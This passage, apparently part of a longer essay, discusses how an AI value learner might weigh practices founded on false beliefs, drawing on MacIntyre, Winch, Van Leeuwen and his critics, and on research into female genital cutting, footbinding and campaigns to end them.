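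Sweets are an external good, since there are always other ways to get them. Strategic imagination of this kind is an internal good, which a person can get only by playing chess or a very similar game. *Missing the point?* (2026), a University of Edinburgh blog essay, describes MacIntyre's other example, portrait painting, whose internal goods include both excellent portraits and living a painter's life. A machine that produced a perfect portrait would please the buyer but would not give the painter that life.

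MacIntyre uses the word "practice" more narrowly than most people do. In *The Nature of the Virtues* (1981), an extract from the book, he defines it as a complex, cooperative and socially established activity with its own standards of excellence. People realise its internal goods by trying to meet those standards, which also extends their abilities and their ideas of what is worth achieving. Football and farming are practices in this sense, but neither noughts and crosses nor planting turnips is.

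The idea of internal goods gives a value learner a reason to protect some practices that rest on false beliefs, but not all of them. An elaborate ceremony with songs and dances that take years to master probably has internal goods, but a rule against eating octopus during pregnancy probably does not.

What the participants count as excellence also matters. Villagers who judge dancers by the beauty of their dancing can keep that standard after learning that dancing does not bring rain, but they could not keep a standard based on how much rain each dancer brings.

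If a value learner starts with a result and searches for the least burdensome way to get it, the search fails for internal goods, because nobody can fully describe the result without mentioning the activity. For example, someone who wants to climb a mountain doesn't get what she wants if a helicopter takes her to the summit.

In village B, taking part in the rite is worth 5 and its burden is 3, for a net value of 2. If the learner builds machines that perform the rite perfectly, the burden falls to 0, but so does the value of taking part, and the villagers lose the net value of 2. They might still enjoy watching the rite, but that is a different good from taking part in it.

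The learner could instead shorten the ceremony and reduce its burden to 1. If the villagers value the short version at 4, its net value is 3 and they are better off. If they value it at only 2, its net value is 1 and they are worse off. The learner cannot tell which is true by measuring the labour saved, because some of that labour may be part of what people value. For example, the cooks may love the two days of cooking together but hate carrying the water. Similarly, the climber would refuse the helicopter but might welcome better boots.

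Some things people value can't be replaced, even though they involve no skill. Winch discussed a report that some Aboriginal Australians carried a stick or stone that they treated as embodying their soul, and that a man who lost this object anointed himself as if he had died. MacIntyre found the idea of carrying one's soul in a stick incoherent. Winch compared the practice to carrying a lock of a lover's hair and feeling guilty about losing it, or to a husband or wife losing a ring. An exact copy of the ring would not make up for losing the original.

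Stein and colleagues report a related survey in which 99 Jewish and 97 Muslim men were asked whether their people would accept any sum of money to give up circumcision forever. Of these, 92 Jewish men and 93 Muslim men said no. It is easy to refuse hypothetical money on behalf of other people, so a value learner should not conclude that either group places infinite value on circumcision. But the answers suggest that offering compensation for a lost practice could insult the people it was meant to help.

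A value learner can protect a practice and still let it change. Under MacIntyre's definition of a practice, people's ideas of what is worth achieving grow as they take part. Chess players, for example, have changed the rules over the centuries. A learner that preserved every detail of a ceremony forever would stop the people who hold it from changing it.

### Practices that harm people

This view could protect cruel practices from criticism. If outsiders should not judge Zande magic by the standards of science, perhaps they should not object when people kill a supposed sorcerer either. The philosopher Ian Jarvie argued that Winch conceded too much to relativism. In his view, people in every culture make value judgements about other cultures and are entitled to do so.

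Winch anticipated part of this complaint. He wrote that treating Zande magic as a coherent way of thinking did not commit him to accepting every magical belief, or everything people did in its name. People also do foolish things in the name of science, and nobody thinks this puts those things beyond criticism. He added that people's beliefs must be checkable against something independent of what they think, because otherwise any opinion would be as good as any other.

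In this reply, Winch makes clear that he did not think any practice was immune to criticism, but he does not say which standards a critic should use. He thought critics could understand what was wrong with a practice only through the problems that arise for people who live with it. That is reasonable advice about where to look, but it offers less protection to people who suffer from a practice and have no say in it, since those in charge may not see their suffering as a problem.

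MacIntyre did not think that internal goods excuse everything, and he allowed that some practices might simply be evil. He also criticised the belief behind Zande crop rites because no failure could refute it. The Azande could always blame someone's evil thoughts. A rite can still have internal goods even if the belief behind it is false.

A value learner can accept that people value a practice for its own sake without giving that value unlimited weight. If a village values its ceremony at 5 per person, that counts in the ceremony's favour, and any harm to others counts against it. The adults who were angry about hospital circumcision would not face the medical risk themselves, so a learner that considered only their attachment to the ceremony would ignore the risk to the baby.

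A value learner may not have to choose between preserving a rite and making it safer. Some of the specialists who perform Jewish circumcisions are doctors, and a family could keep the eighth day, the prayers and the guests while making the operation safer. The people who practise the rite should judge whether the result is still the same rite.

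## Whether the stated beliefs are held as factual beliefs

When a villager says that the ancestors send rain, she may be explaining how she thinks rain comes about. The view that people value the goal assumes this, and it predicts that she will act differently once she learns what causes rain. But she may instead be saying which community she belongs to, or repeating something her elders taught her that she only partly understands. A lesson about the weather might then not change her behaviour, even if she remembers it.

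A value learner has to settle whether people hold their stated beliefs as factual beliefs before it can use de Font-Reaulx's formula, which requires people's own probabilities. Suppose villagers tell every visitor that the ceremony raises the chance of rain from 0.5 to 0.8, but when they decide how much water to store, they plan for a 0.5 chance whether or not they have held it. A learner that relies on what they say will value the ceremony's effect on rain at 6 units. If it relies on their planning instead, it will value that effect at zero and conclude that they get at least 3 units from something else to make up for the burden, and that correcting their stated belief would only tell them what they already assume.

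### Three tests for a factual belief

In *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief* (2014), the philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen separates the content of a thought from the attitude a person takes to it. For example, Bob may believe that coffee is acidic, while Jennifer only hypothesises it. Van Leeuwen thinks the word "belief" covers at least two attitudes. One is factual belief, which is how people hold ordinary information, such as that dogs have noses. Another is religious credence, which guides ritual and identity. A factual belief can be false, and a person can have a religious credence about a matter of fact, such as the age of the Earth.

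He proposes three tests. The first is whether a belief guides action in every setting where it is relevant. Factual beliefs do, whereas imagining stops guiding action when a game of pretend ends. In one experiment, adults and children pretended that a piece of Playdough was a cookie, and the children were startled when an adult really bit it, because they had known throughout the game that it was Playdough.

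Factual beliefs also support further inferences, including those about imaginary events. People who imagine Michelangelo's *David* falling off a boat will imagine it sinking, because they believe marble sinks. They will not come to believe the statue is at the bottom of the sea.

Finally, contrary evidence tends to remove a factual belief whether the person likes it or not. Someone who thinks the cat is outside will stop thinking so when they hear it in the basement.

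Van Leeuwen argues that religious credence generally fails all three tests. It is also distinctive in that people feel that acting on it is virtuous, freely invent new details, and accept it from special authorities such as a guru.

### How religious statements do on the tests

Much of Van Leeuwen's evidence concerns how people's stated beliefs change with the setting. The anthropologist Rita Astuti and the psychologist Paul Harris told some of the Vezo people of Madagascar a story about a ritual, and gave others a plain description of a corpse. They asked both groups whether the dead person could still see, think and so on. People who had heard the ritual story were more likely to say yes. Van Leeuwen concludes that the Vezo have a religious credence that the ancestor can see and a factual belief that the corpse is lifeless. Even during a ritual, people move the body around, treating it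 as an object that cannot move itself.

In *The Factual Belief Fallacy*, Van Leeuwen adds an example from Evans-Pritchard that resembles a rain ceremony. Some peoples put a stone in the fork of a tree to delay the sunset, but they use any stone and treat it as special only during the rite. He also cites a study of Muslim shopkeepers in Marrakech, who could keep 20 dirhams, keep 10 and give 30 to charity, or give 60 to charity and keep nothing. Everyone who chose within about 20 minutes of the call to prayer gave the 60 dirhams, compared with half of those who chose at other times.

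None of these examples requires a second kind of belief. People ignore a match until they want a fire, and they may likewise think a stone has power only when someone uses it properly. The call to prayer may simply have reminded the shopkeepers of a duty they had believed in all day.

On inference, Van Leeuwen cites the Itza' Maya of Guatemala, who say that some people turn into animals, yet do not worry that their pork might be human. This is suggestive, but anyone who thought such transformations were very rare would not worry either.

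His evidence on the third test has weakened since 2014. He relied partly on the claim that failed prophecies deepen commitment, which later archival research contradicted. Hong and colleagues' surveys about unanswered prayers gave mixed results, so religious belief may respond to evidence in some communities and not in others.

Van Leeuwen also cited an experiment in which people who looked at a picture of Rodin's *The Thinker* reported less religious belief, as if analytic thinking had suppressed their credence. Later attempts to repeat that result failed. Farias, van Mulukom and colleagues found no relationship between analytic thinking and supernatural belief in three further studies (*Supernatural belief is not modulated by intuitive thinking style or cognitive inhibition*). Gervais (2025), a co-author of the original experiment, reports only modest links between reasoning and atheism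 in large surveys. A value learner should not expect religious beliefs to disappear when it prompts people to think analytically.

### Taking believers at their word

The philosopher Maarten Boudry and the biologist Jerry Coyne objected that Van Leeuwen's thesis contradicts a great deal of evidence about what people do for their religion. One of their examples is the September 11 hijackers, who doused themselves in flower water because they expected to enter paradise. In their summary on Coyne's blog Why Evolution Is True, *I’m a philosopher! I haz a paper with Maarten Boudry* (2015), they argue that most of the faithful believe what they profess. Irrational beliefs of every kind resist refutation and contradict one another, so these features do not show that religious people hold their doctrines as something less than fact. Boudry and Coyne think secular people find the doctrines so implausible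 that they cannot accept that anyone believes them.

Van Leeuwen, in *Beyond Fakers and Fanatics*, replied that this allows religious people to be only fanatics, who act on doctrine everywhere, or fakers, who knowingly pretend. He argued that if hundreds of millions of people believed in a martyr's paradise the way the hijackers did, there should be millions of suicide attackers. One research project counted 545 suicide attacks worldwide in 2014, the highest annual total up to then.

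That figure shows that the hijackers were not typical believers, but it is much weaker evidence about what typical believers think. Someone can be certain of paradise and still consider such an attack murder, or refuse to leave her children. Coyne also denied that he and Boudry divide believers into only two kinds.

Van Leeuwen holds that ordinary believers are sincere but usually do not notice that their religious credence differs from their factual beliefs. If he is right, a value learner cannot tell which attitude people hold by asking whether they really believe, or whether the ancestors' power is a fact, because people with either attitude will say yes.

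### Beliefs that people only half understand

In the 1960s, an old man among the Dorze of southern Ethiopia asked the French anthropologist Dan Sperber to kill a dragon with a heart of gold. To explain how a sensible man could believe in such a creature, Sperber argued in *Apparently Irrational Beliefs* (1982) that people can accept a statement as true without fully understanding it. They believe in the ordinary way that their elders' teaching is true, but they may spend a lifetime working out what it means.

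On this account, a villager may be sure that the words "the ancestors send rain" are true but have no definite idea how they do it or whether they ever refuse. The belief then gives her little guidance on whether to dig a well. It also gives a learner little to correct, because rainfall records do not contradict a statement with no definite meaning.

Boudry and Coyne point out that people hold much of science in the same way. The average literate person accepts quantum mechanics and leaves the explanation to physicists, just as a Catholic accepts the Trinity and leaves the explanation to theologians. Van Leeuwen answers that a layperson's grasp of quantum mechanics is not a factual belief in his sense either, and that what the layperson factually believes is much plainer, such as that the university has a physics department.

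This answer preserves his distinction but makes it less useful to a value learner. A villager who is vague about rain and one whose identity centers on the ancestors both fail his tests. The first might be grateful for an explanation of the weather, while the second might hear it as an attack on her family.

### Bizarre beliefs with ordinary causes

The philosopher Neil Levy thinks most of Van Leeuwen's evidence reflects what religious beliefs are about. *Believing in Shmeliefs* (Levy, 2024) compares beliefs to maps. A sparse map, such as a pirate's "30 paces from the big palm tree", is still a map, though it is hard to navigate by. People who accept the theory of evolution often fail to notice when a claim about viruses contradicts it, and even scientists fall back on untrained intuitions about science when their minds are busy. In Levy's view, the studies of prayer calls and rituals show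 only that believers act on complicated beliefs when something brings those beliefs to mind.

Van Leeuwen replies that mental slips would not be so well timed. He cites a sociologist's account of Black American churches where worshippers seemed to lose control of their bodies to the Holy Spirit, but every episode she saw ended before the final hymn did. Levy's theory can explain why people forget a belief, but it has more trouble explaining why they set it aside at the appropriate moment.

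Levy also argues that testimony can make a bizarre belief reasonable. Nobody can check most of what they need to know, so people rely on doctors, mechanics and others who seem to know more. Prestige is a fair guide, since people who have succeeded have probably understood something about the world. Suppose a girl thinks there is a 10% chance that the ancestors send rain, and each trusted elder who independently confirms it triples the odds. After hearing four elders, she should be 90% confident. If all four are repeating what one grandmother told them, she should be only 25% confident, but she may have no way of knowing that they share a source.

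A person who believes something on testimony can have a good reason to ignore evidence. The girl may disregard an AI system's rainfall records because she has no grounds to trust the system, and a learner could mistake this for religious credence. Trust may also explain a finding Van Leeuwen cites about people leaving cults. In 71% of cases, a conflict of values set off the final stage of doubt, such as when a member decided that the guru had behaved immorally. Van Leeuwen infers that the members' beliefs did not rest on evidence. But if they had accepted the doctrines on the guru's word, learning that he was a bad man gave them a reason to doubt what he had taught.

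Levy accepts that people sometimes profess beliefs they don't hold. In one survey, researchers showed Americans unlabelled photographs of the crowds at the Obama and Trump inaugurations and asked which was larger. About 15% of Trump voters picked Trump's, although it was plainly smaller. Levy thinks they were expressing support for their side. He adds that many people have no opinion until they are asked for one in a survey, and make up an answer on the spot. An anthropologist who asks villagers why they hold their ceremony could likewise prompt them to make up a belief that justifies it.

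Ryan (2024), in *Credo in unam credentiam*, goes further and argues that religious beliefs are standard beliefs. He defines a belief as how a person takes the world to be and acts on that basis, as when someone who believes it is raining carries an umbrella. The different content of religious beliefs proves little, since beliefs about rain and sunshine also differ in content. Their function can differ too, but Ryan holds that they still aim to represent the world correctly. He objects to philosophers who treat cases like the umbrella as the model and discard whatever does not fit, because this excludes some of people's most deeply held beliefs.

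Ryan's objection is a good reason not to treat religious people as confused about their own minds. But a value learner can't use it to predict what will happen after a correction, because people who aim at truth can still differ in how readily they change their minds.

### Half-confidence

A simpler explanation for much of this behaviour is that many believers are not very sure. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues this in his review of Van Leeuwen's 2023 book *Religion as Make-Believe* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. The book describes a churchgoer who blamed a demon for a shock from a coffeemaker but also had the machine repaired. Schwitzgebel points out that someone who is 75% confident that a demon did it still has good reason to repair the coffeemaker. An ordinary belief held with moderate confidence would lead to doubts and backup plans.

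He also asks why believers feel pressure to reconcile religion with science. Nobody minds believing that the Earth is old while imagining that it is young. Yet he conjectures, as a claim to be tested, that most self-described believers will reject either the science or the literal reading of scripture, as if both answered the same question. A value learner could look for the same reaction in a village. Villagers who argue with a weather forecaster probably take the ceremony to be about the weather, while those who listen with interest and keep dancing may not.

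### "Think" and "believe"

Everyday language gives Van Leeuwen's view some independent support. When he remarked that an Anglican minister believed there was a copper beech in his garden, the minister objected, "That's not a belief. That's a fact!"

Van Leeuwen, Kara Weisman and Tanya Luhrmann tested this contrast in *To Believe Is Not to Think* (2021). They asked people in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu to complete sentences with "thinks" or "believes", or the nearest local verbs. In all five places, people tended to choose different verbs for religious and matter-of-fact beliefs, even when the content stayed the same and only the surrounding story changed. The pattern appears in languages unrelated to English, such as Thai and Mandarin (*Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*).

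The studies show that people in very different cultures recognise some difference between the two cases, but not that it is the difference Van Leeuwen describes. People also say "I believe the shop is open" when they are unsure, so the choice of verb could reflect lower confidence. A value learner could use the verb as an easily observed first clue and then look at what people do.

### Acting on a belief one rejects

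People's conduct can also mislead an observer about what they believe. In *Believing What We Do Not Believe* (2016), the psychologist Jane Risen describes people who follow superstitions they judge to be false. She argues that noticing an error and correcting it are separate steps, and that people sometimes notice that an intuition is wrong but follow it anyway, which she calls acquiescence. Psychologists often assume instead that a quick intuition prevails only if slower reasoning fails to catch the error. A person may knock on wood while knowing that it does nothing, because knocking is easy and not knocking feels risky.

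Non-believers behave similarly toward religion. Alogna, Bering and colleagues (2019) note in *Religious Intuitions and the Nature of "Belief"* that atheists are reluctant to sell their souls.

People who acquiesce have already accepted the correction. If they still attend a rain ceremony, they may just feel uneasy about skipping it, and would perhaps be glad to be rid of that feeling. A learner should not conclude that they secretly expect rain or that they love the rite.

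### Hedges, precautions and bets

A hedge protects people in case a belief turns out to be false, as when a village holds its rain ceremony and also stores water. Hedging alone does not show that the villagers doubt the ceremony, because by their own account the ceremony leaves a 0.2 chance of no rain. If stored water is worth 10 in a dry season, storing it is worth 2 to them on average, so they should store it whenever what they give up to do so is worth less than 2.

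The amount they spend is more informative. Without the ceremony, they would put the chance of a dry season at 0.5, which makes the same water worth 5. A tank that costs 3 is therefore worth buying only if they have skipped the ceremony. Villagers who buy it either way are acting as if the ceremony makes little difference to the rain. But they could also dread drought so much that they overspend on safety, in which case the purchase would not show which attitude they take to the ancestors.

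Other precautions would be pointless if the belief were true. Sperber reported that the Dorze consider the leopard a Christian animal that keeps the fasts of the Ethiopian church, yet they guard their livestock just as carefully on fast days. Suppose a day of guarding costs $1, and leaving the herd unguarded on an ordinary day loses $10 of livestock on average. A herder who is 80% sure that leopards fast still expects to lose $2 by leaving the herd alone on a fast day, so he should guard it. He should stay home only if he is more than 90% sure. A herder who guards on fast days may therefore believe that leopards fast without being nearly certain of it, and he could even be certain if he is also guarding against hyenas or thieves.

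Bets can measure confidence. Someone who thinks the chance of rain after the ceremony is 0.8 should pay up to 0.80 for a ticket worth 1 if it rains, while someone who plans as if the chance is 0.5 should pay no more than 0.50. If the village dances when clouds gather, a high price may reflect the clouds rather than the ceremony, so the learner would need to choose at random which seasons have a ceremony and compare what a villager would pay in seasons with and without one.

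Levy warns that people paid for accurate answers may report what they think the experimenter wants. A bet on rain largely avoids this problem, because the weather decides who wins. But a farmer who fears ruin might bet on drought as insurance, and a villager who rejects superstition might still feel that betting against rain tempts fate.

Loyalty can also keep people from betting against something they doubt. Morewedge, Tang and Larrick, in *Betting Your Favorite to Win* (2018), found that more than 45% of the college sports fans in one experiment turned down a free $5 bet against their own team. Fans accepted such bets more readily when the reward was larger. A learner could also offer larger rewards, but one large enough to overcome a poor villager's loyalty might also pay her to do something she considers shameful.

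## What happened to practices when the beliefs behind them were challenged

To learn what people would do without a belief behind their practice, a value learner needs cases in which people heard that such a belief was false. Bets and precautions can only help it judge how confident people are in the belief. Those who stop after hearing this may have wanted only the promised result, as in village A, while those who continue may value the rite itself, as in village B, or what it shows their neighbours, as in village C.

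The best-documented case is female genital cutting, the removal or injury of part of a girl's external genitals for non-medical reasons. About 200 million women and girls in 30 countries have undergone it. It has no known health benefits. *Female genital cutting without a cutting norm* (Efferson, Vogt and colleagues) lists its harms as severe pain, bleeding, infection, psychological trauma, infertility and potentially fatal complications in childbirth. In the most severe form, infibulation, the cutter removes tissue and closes the wound, leaving only a small opening for urine and menstrual blood.

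Governments and charities have challenged the beliefs behind female genital cutting for decades, and researchers have recorded how families responded. Parents usually make the decision and their daughters suffer the harm, so a family's attachment to the practice is no reason to preserve it.

### Safer cutting instead of no cutting

In the 1990s, campaigns against female genital cutting in Egypt mainly stressed its immediate physical dangers. Many families responded by having a doctor cut their daughters. El-Gibaly, Aziz and Abou Hussein (2019), in *Health care providers’ and mothers’ perceptions about the medicalization*, report that among girls and young women up to age 19, the share of cutting done by health professionals rose from 55% in 1995 to 74% in 2014. They think the campaigns may have contributed. A 1994 decree had also allowed doctors to perform cutting in designated facilities.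 The health ministry banned it there again because girls had died in hospitals.

Most of the mothers and health workers interviewed gave custom as the main reason for cutting. One nurse called a doctor to her home, and he told her that her daughter did not need to be cut. She asked him to remove a tiny piece anyway, so that people would not talk. She wanted her neighbours to regard her daughter as cut, which makes her case a clear example of village C.

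Kimani, Kabiru and colleagues (2020), in *Female genital mutilation/cutting*, found a similar change in two of the three Kenyan communities they studied. Abagusii and Somali families increasingly asked health workers to cut their daughters, at home or in private clinics. The families expected fewer complications, and the girls' quick recovery made the cutting easier to hide from the police. The Kuria, who cut girls in public as a rite of passage, hardly mentioned this option, and a few said it would violate their culture and bring sanctions. The public ceremony seems to be part of what makes the rite valid for them. That fits village B, but it also fits village C, since a ceremony in a clinic has no audience.

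The campaigns corrected the belief that cutting is safe, but most families had other reasons for cutting their daughters. They said they did it to follow custom, to make their daughters marriageable and to keep them chaste, and warnings about bleeding did not contradict any of these reasons. The move to clinics therefore shows that parents cared about their daughters' health as well as the benefits they expected from cutting, but not what they would have done if they had stopped expecting those benefits.

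Having a health worker do the cutting was also less safe than it seemed. Kimani and colleagues note that it does not prevent long-term medical, psychological or sexual harm, and that a health worker may remove more tissue when a girl is under anaesthetic and does not resist.

Some families stopped cutting their daughters. In Egypt, 65% of daughters aged 17 to 20 had undergone genital cutting in 2014, compared with 93% of their mothers, according to *Community gender systems and a daughter's risk of female genital mutilation/cutting*. In Kenya, the share of women aged 15 to 49 who had been cut fell from 38% in 1998 to 21% in 2014.

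### Opposing infibulation but refusing to reverse it

Johansen (2017), in *Virility, pleasure and female genital mutilation/cutting*, interviewed 36 Somali and Sudanese women and men in Norway. Nearly all opposed infibulation, but many also resisted surgery to open the scar it leaves. Norwegian clinics offer this surgery, with pain relief, for about €34. Traditionally, a husband in Sudan or southern Somalia opens the scar by penetration, which can take days or weeks and causes the woman severe pain. Some doctors estimated that only a third to a half of the women who came to a clinic to discuss the operation went through with it.

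Sudanese men in particular saw opening the scar themselves as proof of manhood. One Sudanese woman said her husband had agreed to surgery only after she promised to keep it secret. He blamed pressure from his friends, but she suspected that opening the scar himself mattered to him too. If she was right, he valued both what his friends would think and the achievement itself, so he belonged partly in village C and partly in village B. Somali couples were more willing to choose surgery and usually described it as a way of caring for the wife.

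Many people also feared that a larger opening would spoil the husband's pleasure and lead him to seek another woman. This fear rests partly on an anatomical mistake. Infibulation closes the labia but leaves the vagina untouched, so removing the seal does not change the vagina's size or muscle tone. Most of the public employees Johansen interviewed knew that infibulation had this sexual meaning, but none discussed it in their work with these communities. A school nurse who had led many discussion groups on cutting was surprised to realise she had talked only about the law and health.

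These couples had learned some of the facts but still held false beliefs about others, so their resistance is weak evidence that they valued infibulation for its own sake. Some of them wanted a stable marriage and thought a small opening would protect it, which is how people in village A reason about rain.

The stated opposition to infibulation may also be weaker than it sounds. *Blurred transitions of female genital cutting in a Norwegian Somali community* reports that many people kept their views to themselves. Several suspected that those who spoke out against cutting did so to avoid moral and legal condemnation in Norway.

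### A convention that no family can leave alone

The most influential theory of why female genital cutting survives is that no family can stop alone without hurting its daughters' chances of marriage. In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996), the political scientist Gerry Mackie argued that such practices began in empires where powerful men kept many wives and wanted to be sure the children were theirs. Other families copied the practice to marry their daughters upward. Eventually, parents believed that no man would marry an uncut woman, and men believed that an uncut woman would be unfaithful. Mackie compares this to a theatre audience in which everyone is standing. All would be more comfortable sitting, but anyone who sits down alone cannot see the stage.

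He cites a 1980 survey of 110 Somali university students. About 60% of both the women and the men wanted cutting abolished, yet 66% of the women and 50% of the men planned to have their own daughters cut.

Mackie also describes the "belief trap", a belief that seems too dangerous to test. Some groups in Nigeria believe that a baby will die if its head touches the clitoris during birth, and no mother would risk her child to find out. Women may also have nothing to compare their own experience with. Infibulated Sudanese women told an interviewer that their urination was normal, but when she asked how long it took, they said about 15 minutes. Information from other countries can help people escape a belief trap, because uncut women there have already given birth to healthy babies.

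His model for ending cutting is the end of footbinding in China, where for about a thousand years families had broken and bound their daughters' feet. In the 1890s, reformers explained the harm and pointed out that the rest of the world did not do this. They also asked parents to pledge not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, the share of girls with bound feet was 99% in 1889, 94% in 1899 and zero in 1919.

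Efferson and colleagues express the theory in symbols. A marriage is worth b to a family, cutting costs it c, and a match succeeds only if both families cut or neither does. If a share q of families cut their daughters, the expected payoffs are:

cutting: qb − c

not cutting: (1 − q)b

A family does equally well by cutting or not cutting when the share of families that cut is q = (b + c)/2b. If b is 10 and c is 2, this tipping point is 60%. Above it, every family does better by cutting, and the practice spreads to everyone. Below it, the practice dies out.

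The formula also suggests how clinics might prolong cutting. Suppose a health campaign convinces families that c is 6. The tipping point rises to 80%, so if the campaign persuades just over 20% of families to stop, the rest will stop too. If families then find a clinic they trust and decide that c is only 1, the tipping point falls to 55%, and the campaign must persuade more than 45% of them.

### Cutting and non-cutting neighbours

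If this theory is right, either nearly all families in a community will cut their daughters or nearly none will. Efferson and colleagues tested this in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira. Parents may not say truthfully whether their daughters have been cut, so the researchers looked for physical evidence. In Gezira, families put henna on a young girl's feet only when she is cut, and traces stay on her toenails for weeks. Photographers took pictures of the feet of girls starting primary school, and doctors asked the girls during a routine examination whether they had been "purified". The study covered about 2,300 girls.

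One community had an estimated cutting rate of 100%. All the others fell between 0% and 100%, with no gap separating high rates from low ones. Charles Efferson told Müller in *Female genital cutting is largely a family matter* that families who cut and families who do not live "door to door".

Efferson and colleagues' results count against one possible defense of Mackie, that each community contains two separate marriage pools, one that cuts girls and one that does not. When they added this possibility to their model, the mixture was not stable. They also measured the unspoken attitudes of 2,260 adults by testing how readily they associated cut and uncut girls with good or bad words. Two rival norms should have produced two clusters of scores, but the scores formed only one.

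Marriage may still matter. In every community, people differed on whether their family would refuse a match because of the other family's cutting practices. Each family may have its own threshold for stopping. *Changing Culture and Norms in Developing Countries* (La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) reviews research in Burkina Faso suggesting that some communities there have a tipping point and others do not.

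Evidence from Ethiopia also counts against the marriage theory, though not against social influence. *Social clustering of preference for female genital mutilation/cutting in south-central Ethiopia* mapped the relationships of 5,163 Arsi Oromo adults. Only 6.3% endorsed cutting as something families do to match one another. People's preferences appeared to spread among those who chatted, respected one another or borrowed money from one another, but the networks in which they sought marriage advice showed no clear sign of maintaining the practice.

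*The socioeconomic dynamics of trends in female genital mutilation/cutting across Africa* found that cutting declined proportionally faster in countries where it was already less common. This fits Mackie's account of cutting as a convention, because a convention should weaken faster as fewer people follow it. But the same pattern could appear if those countries had begun to change earlier.

A value learner would act very differently under the two theories. On Mackie's account, most families would be relieved to stop together, and the learner should help them do so. On the account of Efferson and colleagues, many families have their own reasons for cutting. They may think that their religion requires it, or that it makes a girl feminine. Families that believe God commands cutting, or that love the custom, would not stop just because their neighbours had. The first resemble village A, except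 that their aim is obedience rather than rain, and the second resemble village B.

### The halfway option

Families can also move to a milder form of cutting. Gulesci, Jindani and colleagues (2021), in *A Stepping Stone Approach to Understanding Harmful Norms*, surveyed 4,130 households in Somalia, where 98% of women aged 15 to 49 have undergone cutting. Until the 1990s, nearly all cutting was infibulation. Most families then switched to a form that Somalis call "Sunna", which they regard as milder. The switch came around the time religious leaders, after human-rights campaigns, rejected infibulation and endorsed Sunna as consistent with Islam. Families may have switched because they wanted to do what their religion required and had now heard a different account of what that was, or because they copied one another.

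Gulesci and colleagues ask when a milder form of a harmful practice leads people to abandon the practice altogether. In their model, each option has a value to a family, and families face a social penalty for differing from others. Suppose infibulation is worth 0 to a family, milder cutting 4 and no cutting 8. The penalty is 3 for being one step away from everyone else and 10 for being two steps away. While everyone infibulates, a family that stopped cutting would get 8 − 10 = −2, which is less than 0, so it doesn't stop. A family that switched to milder cutting would get 4 − 3 = 1, so it switches. Once everyone has switched, a family that stopped cutting would get 8 − 3 = 5, which is more than 4, so families stop cutting altogether.

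But if the penalty for the last step is 5 instead of 3, a family that stops gets only 3, so everyone stays with milder cutting, and this halfway option becomes the new norm. The 2021 paper left open which of these outcomes would occur in Somalia and whether it would vary between communities. La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott report that a later version applied three tests, and all three suggested that milder cutting will remain the norm unless something else changes.

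Even the size of the shift is uncertain. Johansen notes that people use "sunna" for every type of cutting, and that doctors often find infibulation in women who say they had the milder form. A value learner that relied on families' reports could infer that it had reduced the harm when it had mainly changed what families call the cutting.

### Law, work and outside pressure

It is hard to know how much correcting a belief contributes to ending a practice, because other changes usually come at the same time. The end of footbinding is an example. The anthropologist Hill Gates surveyed women in China and found that almost none remembered hearing any campaign against it. She also found that footbinding was more common where girls did work they could do with bound feet, such as making textiles at home. In her view, it declined when factory goods replaced what they made. Mackie replies that reformers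 may have influenced these women indirectly, and that her findings add to his theory without contradicting it. If Gates is right, families kept up footbinding while it suited their household economy and stopped when that economy changed.

The new Nationalist government also banned footbinding in 1912. China's Manchu rulers had banned it in 1665 with severe penalties and failed completely, so a ban is not enough by itself, but it may help once opinion has begun to change.

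Villagers in Senegal began making pledges against female genital cutting in the late 1990s without having heard of Mackie's theory, and Mackie took their success as support for it. The charity Tostan had been running a three-year programme in such villages, which addressed institutional, material and personal factors as well as social norms, according to *The evolution of social norms interventions for health promotion*. The pledges may have worked, but the villagers who joined them had also spent a long time learning and talking about many other things.

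Modernization does not always weaken a practice. In Sudan, infibulation was harsher in the cities, even though they had more schools and doctors. Mackie reports that 70% of urban women had their infibulation closed again after giving birth, compared with 28% of rural women.

### What campaigns changed

Researchers can separate some of these influences by comparing people who encountered a campaign with similar people who did not. The result depends heavily on what the researchers measure.

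Olunuga, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of the Stopcut project on the practice of Female Genital Mutilation/Cutting*, studied a three-year project in south-west Nigeria that taught communities about the health risks of cutting and the law against it. They surveyed 413 people and used statistical weights to make project participants and non-participants comparable. Participants knew more about the consequences of cutting and were 53 percentage points more likely to know of the law. They were also 16 points more likely to say they would report a case. But they were about 8 points more likely to say they intended to practise cutting.

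Olunuga and colleagues call this last result unexpected, but elsewhere in the paper they contradict it by saying that the project reduced the intention to cut. The study also counted people as participants if they said they had attended at least two activities, so participants may have differed from the others in ways that the weights did not correct for. Above all, the study did not count how many girls families had cut since the project began. It gives decent evidence that people learned what the project taught but no reliable evidence about what they did afterwards.

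In an experiment in Sudan, a film changed attitudes toward female genital cutting. UZH News' *Changing Cultural Attitudes on Female Genital Cutting through Entertainment* describes how Sonja Vogt, Charles Efferson and colleagues produced four versions of a family drama. Three included a 27-minute subplot in which relatives argued about whether to have the family's girls cut and finally decided against it. One subplot dealt with personal values such as health, purity and religious duty, another with marriage prospects, and the third with both. Maine Public's *What If 'Days Of Our Lives' Had A Female Genital Mutilation Subplot?* (2016) reports that 73% of those who saw a subplot had a relatively positive view of an uncut girl, compared with 35% of those who saw none.

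Only the film that combined both kinds of argument still had an effect a week later. This would be expected if families have several of the villages' reasons at once, because an argument that answers only one reason leaves the others in place. However, the experiment measured attitudes, so it cannot show whether any family made a different decision about a daughter.

La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott review several studies that did measure cutting. In Sierra Leone, where cutting is part of a girl's initiation into a women's society called Bondo, Lucia Corno and Eliana La Ferrara evaluated two programmes. One held community discussions about the effects of cutting on health and education. The other encouraged people to keep the ceremony but replace the cutting with a different sign of their own choice. Three years later, each programme had lowered a girl's chance of being cut by 7 to 8 percentage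 points, or about 23%.

The success of the discussions suggests that people care about outcomes and will respond to facts about them. The second programme suggests that many families wanted what the ceremony provides, including training, friendships and recognition as a woman, and did not need the cutting. Most families in both programmes did not change their decision.

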